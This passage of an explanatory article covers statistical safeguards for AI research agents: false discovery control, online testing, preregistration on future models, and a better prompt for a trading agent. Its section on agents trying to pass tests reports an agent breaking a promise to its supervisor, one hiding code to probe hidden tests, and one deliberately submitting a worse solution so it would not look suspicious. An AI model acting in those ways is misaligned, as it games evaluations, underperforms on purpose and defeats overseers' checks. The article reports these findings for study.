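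Guo used simulated candidates that were no better than the margin to test why the candidate should be fixed first. A candidate chosen on separate data passed 0.05% of the time. When the agent picked the best of 64 variants and tested it on the same data, the pass rate rose to 3.8%. Testing the chosen variant on new data alone lowered the rate to 0.06%, so trying many variants did no harm as long as the final test used fresh data.

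In another simulation, some changes helped in one setting and hurt in another. When a rule corrected for multiple testing but used only the first setting, 62% of its adoptions were false. The full method made no false adoptions in 5,000 runs, but it accepted only 25% of the real improvements. A much simpler rule, which compared average scores in both settings and made no correction for the number of candidates, had a false adoption rate of 3.4% and accepted 87% of the real improvements. Measuring both settings mattered more here than correcting for the number of trials. Our firm could require a gain in both 7-day and 60-day engagement, which would block the notification trick.

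The correction matters more when good changes are rare. Guo found that when every candidate is worthless, an agent that keeps applying an uncorrected test will almost certainly adopt at least one within 500 steps. A hurdle that adjusts to the agent's own trials also needs protection, because near-copies among those trials can lower it, as they lowered Gençay's live bar.

### Limiting the share of false findings

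A scientist who asks for promising hypotheses wants a list, and can usually tolerate a few mistakes in it. Replaying the agent can correct one headline p-value, but a list calls for control of the false discovery rate. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Suppose an agent has tested ten hypotheses and the scientist wants no more than 5% of the accepted ones to be false on average:

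1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the kth smallest a limit of 0.05 × k/10.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Accept that hypothesis and every one ranked above it.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
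| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.20 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

The third hypothesis is over its own limit but passes because the fifth is within its limit. Ten separate 5% tests would have accepted six hypotheses, and a Bonferroni correction would have accepted two.

If m is the number of hypotheses tested and m₀ is the number for which there is no real effect, *Anchored multiple testing* (2026) states the guarantee as

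false discovery rate ≤ 0.05 × m₀ / m

This holds if the p-values are independent, or if they depend on each other in a particular positive way.

The procedure needs every hypothesis the agent scored. If the agent had really tested forty and dropped thirty with p-values above 0.05, the limits would be 0.05 × k/40, and only the top hypothesis would pass. *OmniScientist* (2026), a system that carries out research projects, therefore counts every test it attempts, including those it runs while fixing its code.

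The guarantee also covers only the list as a whole. If the scientist follows up only the two most surprising findings, a much larger share of them may be false.

Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but an agent usually decides what to test next as it goes. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) uses a method called LORD, which starts with a small allowance for error, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery. In an example with five ideas for improving a classifier, the second idea had a p-value of 0.048 and failed because its limit was 0.0025.

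The limit then fell to 0.0006 for the third idea, so an idea with a p-value of 0.002 would have passed if tested second but failed if tested third. It therefore makes sense for the agent to test its most promising ideas early. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, testing each one separately at the 5% level gave a false discovery rate of 41%, compared with about 1% for LORD. The target was 5%, so LORD was stricter than necessary and probably missed some real effects.

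In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of correction on agents that look for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as how often it makes cats orange when asked for pictures of cats in kitchens. Without a correction, the methods they tested had false discovery rates of 40% to 95%.

They then let each method use half of its queries to find patterns and the other half to test them on new outputs. They expressed the evidence as e-values, which resemble the payout from a $1 bet against a hypothesis of no effect. If there is no effect, the average payout is at most $1. With ten hypotheses and a 10% target, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 100, and two discoveries need at least 50 each. This guarantee holds however the hypotheses are related, unlike the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee, so it suits an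 agent that keeps testing variations on one idea.

The false discovery rate fell to around the 10% target, but the number of true discoveries also fell, by 36% on average. Madras and colleagues recovered some of the lost discoveries with a method that adjusts to the number of hypotheses the agent ends up testing. They could also generate new data by querying the model again, which an investor can't do with a market.

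Testing more hypotheses requires more data for each, but the amount needed grows much more slowly than the number of hypotheses. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) suggests planning cautiously by assuming that each of M hypotheses must pass at the target error rate divided by M. With 100 hypotheses and a 5% target, the p-value threshold is 0.0005. To detect the same effect 80% of the time, each hypothesis then needs about 2.4 times as much data as it would if tested alone.

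### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration protects a study because the researcher commits to an analysis before the data exist. An agent that already has the data can run a hundred analyses in a few minutes and then write a plan for the best one. The date on that plan shows only that the user registered it before publishing.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* offers a way around this for studies in which a language model produces the data, for example by labelling texts. The researcher:

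1. develops the prompts and settings on current models
2. registers them, together with the analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible
3. waits for the first eligible model to come out
4. runs the registered analysis on that model

She can't have tuned her prompts to the new model's mistakes, since she had no access to it.

The paper tested this on two questions with known answers. The share of peer reviews from 2020 written by AI should be zero, and people should eat fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days half the time. Eleven combinations of prompt and settings, run on models from four companies, sometimes gave false effects, meaning at least 3% AI-written reviews or at least 53% of second days lower in calories. On the next model, the false effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the food diaries.

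The researchers also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of seven combinations that had given a false effect on the previous model did not give one on Grok.

The 53% threshold makes the diary result hard to interpret. With 100 pairs of days, a coin toss would reach 53% about 31% of the time. According to the paper's full results, 24% of all usable combinations reached it. Of those that reached it on one model, 27% did so again on the next. Success on one model therefore barely predicted success on the next, as one would expect if most of it was luck. Testing on a new model removes that luck, but the researcher still needs a proper significance threshold. Only two of the 184 usable results reached 59%, which the paper gives as the 5% significance level, and neither did so on the next model.

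Waiting for a better model would not be enough alone. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false effect with at least one combination, so a researcher free to search could have found one. The wait is short, with a median of about ten days. A researcher could still register many versions privately and publish the one that works, although registries try to block near-duplicates and some eventually make all registrations public.

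This method would not help our user, because a new language model doesn't create new prices for the last five years. For her, preregistration means fixing a strategy now and judging it on prices from 2027 onwards. The strategy then wouldn't need to clear a benchmark that accounts for luck in selection.

### Training an agent to test properly

All these corrections assume that each p-value is valid. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose suitable statistical tests. The model first imitated 3,851 worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then practised on simulated data, where its reward depended mostly on how close its p-value was to that of a reference analysis.

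They tested it on 425 questions based on real data from economics, biology and medicine. On the harder ones, which included outliers and other traps, the larger version of Fisher-R1 reached the right conclusion 66% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. Guessing would be right half the time. When the p-value also had to be close to the reference, the figures fell to 33% and 31%. GPT-5.4 was better at reaching the right conclusion on the easier questions.

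Each question asked for one test of one hypothesis, and Miao and colleagues say their evaluation doesn't cover corrections for multiple comparisons. An agent with this training could still run a hundred sound tests and report the best result, much as GPT-6 Luna did. A similar reward might teach an agent to account for its own search, if the training data included many cases with no real effect to find.

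### An agent may try to pass the test

A strategy can look good in a backtest by luck, but it can't find out what the next test will be. An agent that builds a strategy or a program, however, may have learned during training to work out what its grader rewards and to pursue that.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this tendency. An agent that follows its grader behaves the same way as one that follows its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that company leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

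The copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but they needed that tool to finish a coding task. The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

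The percentages show that more training of this kind can make good behaviour depend on the model's beliefs about what will be rewarded. A good score on something the agent recognises as a test is then weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The percentages don't measure how often a released agent would break a promise, because these models were unfinished and the researchers had planted beliefs in them.

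Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. A method like the Ladder limits what an agent can learn from its scores, but not what its code can read while it runs. In another of their examples, a Claude Mythos model got access to the correct answers and submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Checking for impossibly high scores, such as Gençay's Sharpe ratio of 35, is therefore a much less reliable way to detect leakage if the agent expects the check.

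Freezing the result restores some of the protection. Once an agent has handed over a finished trading rule, the rule can't change in response to a test that the user runs on her own computer. She still has to check that it contains nothing written for the test, such as a lookup table. If the agent itself will keep making the decisions, there is no finished rule to freeze, so she would need tests that look like ordinary work and would have to keep checking its results after she starts using it.

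### A better instruction for the trading agent

Our user originally asked for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio above 1.5 over the last five years. She could ask instead:

"Find a trading strategy that could replace my index fund from January 2027 and earn more for its risk after costs. Use prices from 2002 to 2021, and score at most 20 versions across all runs. Keep a record of every version, including the failures. I have withheld the prices from 2022 to 2026 and will test your final choice on them once. Recommend a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio over the twenty years is above 0.9. Otherwise, report that you found nothing good enough, which is just as useful to me."

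If the user states her real aim, the agent knows what the Sharpe ratio is for. A strategy that sells insurance against market crashes might pass the threshold, but an agent that knows she wants to replace her index fund has a reason to reject it or warn her.

The budget of 20 versions and the longer record reduce how much luck can raise the best score. The best of 20 independent worthless strategies would score about 0.43 on average over twenty years, compared with 1.13 for the best of 100 over five years. The budget has to cover all runs, because otherwise starting a new run would reset the count.

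With the same prior as before, a strategy needs a score of about 0.9 over twenty years for its shrunken estimate to match the index fund's 0.58. This threshold is lower than the 1.5 needed over five years, but the chance that any of 20 worthless strategies reaches it is below 0.1%. A strategy with a true ratio of 1.0 would reach it 67% of the time, compared with 13% for the five-year threshold. However, the market may have changed since the older prices were recorded, and the agent would need lists of the companies that existed at the time.

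With the complete record, she can check the number of trials and estimate how much the true ratios vary. If they vary less than she assumed, 0.9 is too low. The software that runs the backtests should write the record and enforce the budget, since an agent could miscount or have a reason to leave something out.

The untouched data give her a check that the search couldn't influence. Five years are too few to confirm that a strategy is good, and the agent may have read about those years in training, but they can rule out some bad strategies. If she rejects any strategy that lost money relative to government notes in 2022–2026, she will reject half of all worthless strategies and only about 1% of those with a true ratio of 1.0. The check would protect her less if she tested a second strategy on the same years, so she should use it only once.

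An agent that is allowed to report finding nothing has one less reason to keep searching until a strategy passes by luck. Under the original instruction, an agent that reported finding no good strategy had failed, even if none existed. The new wording will help only if the agent believes it, so she should accept such a report as finished work rather than rerun the search.
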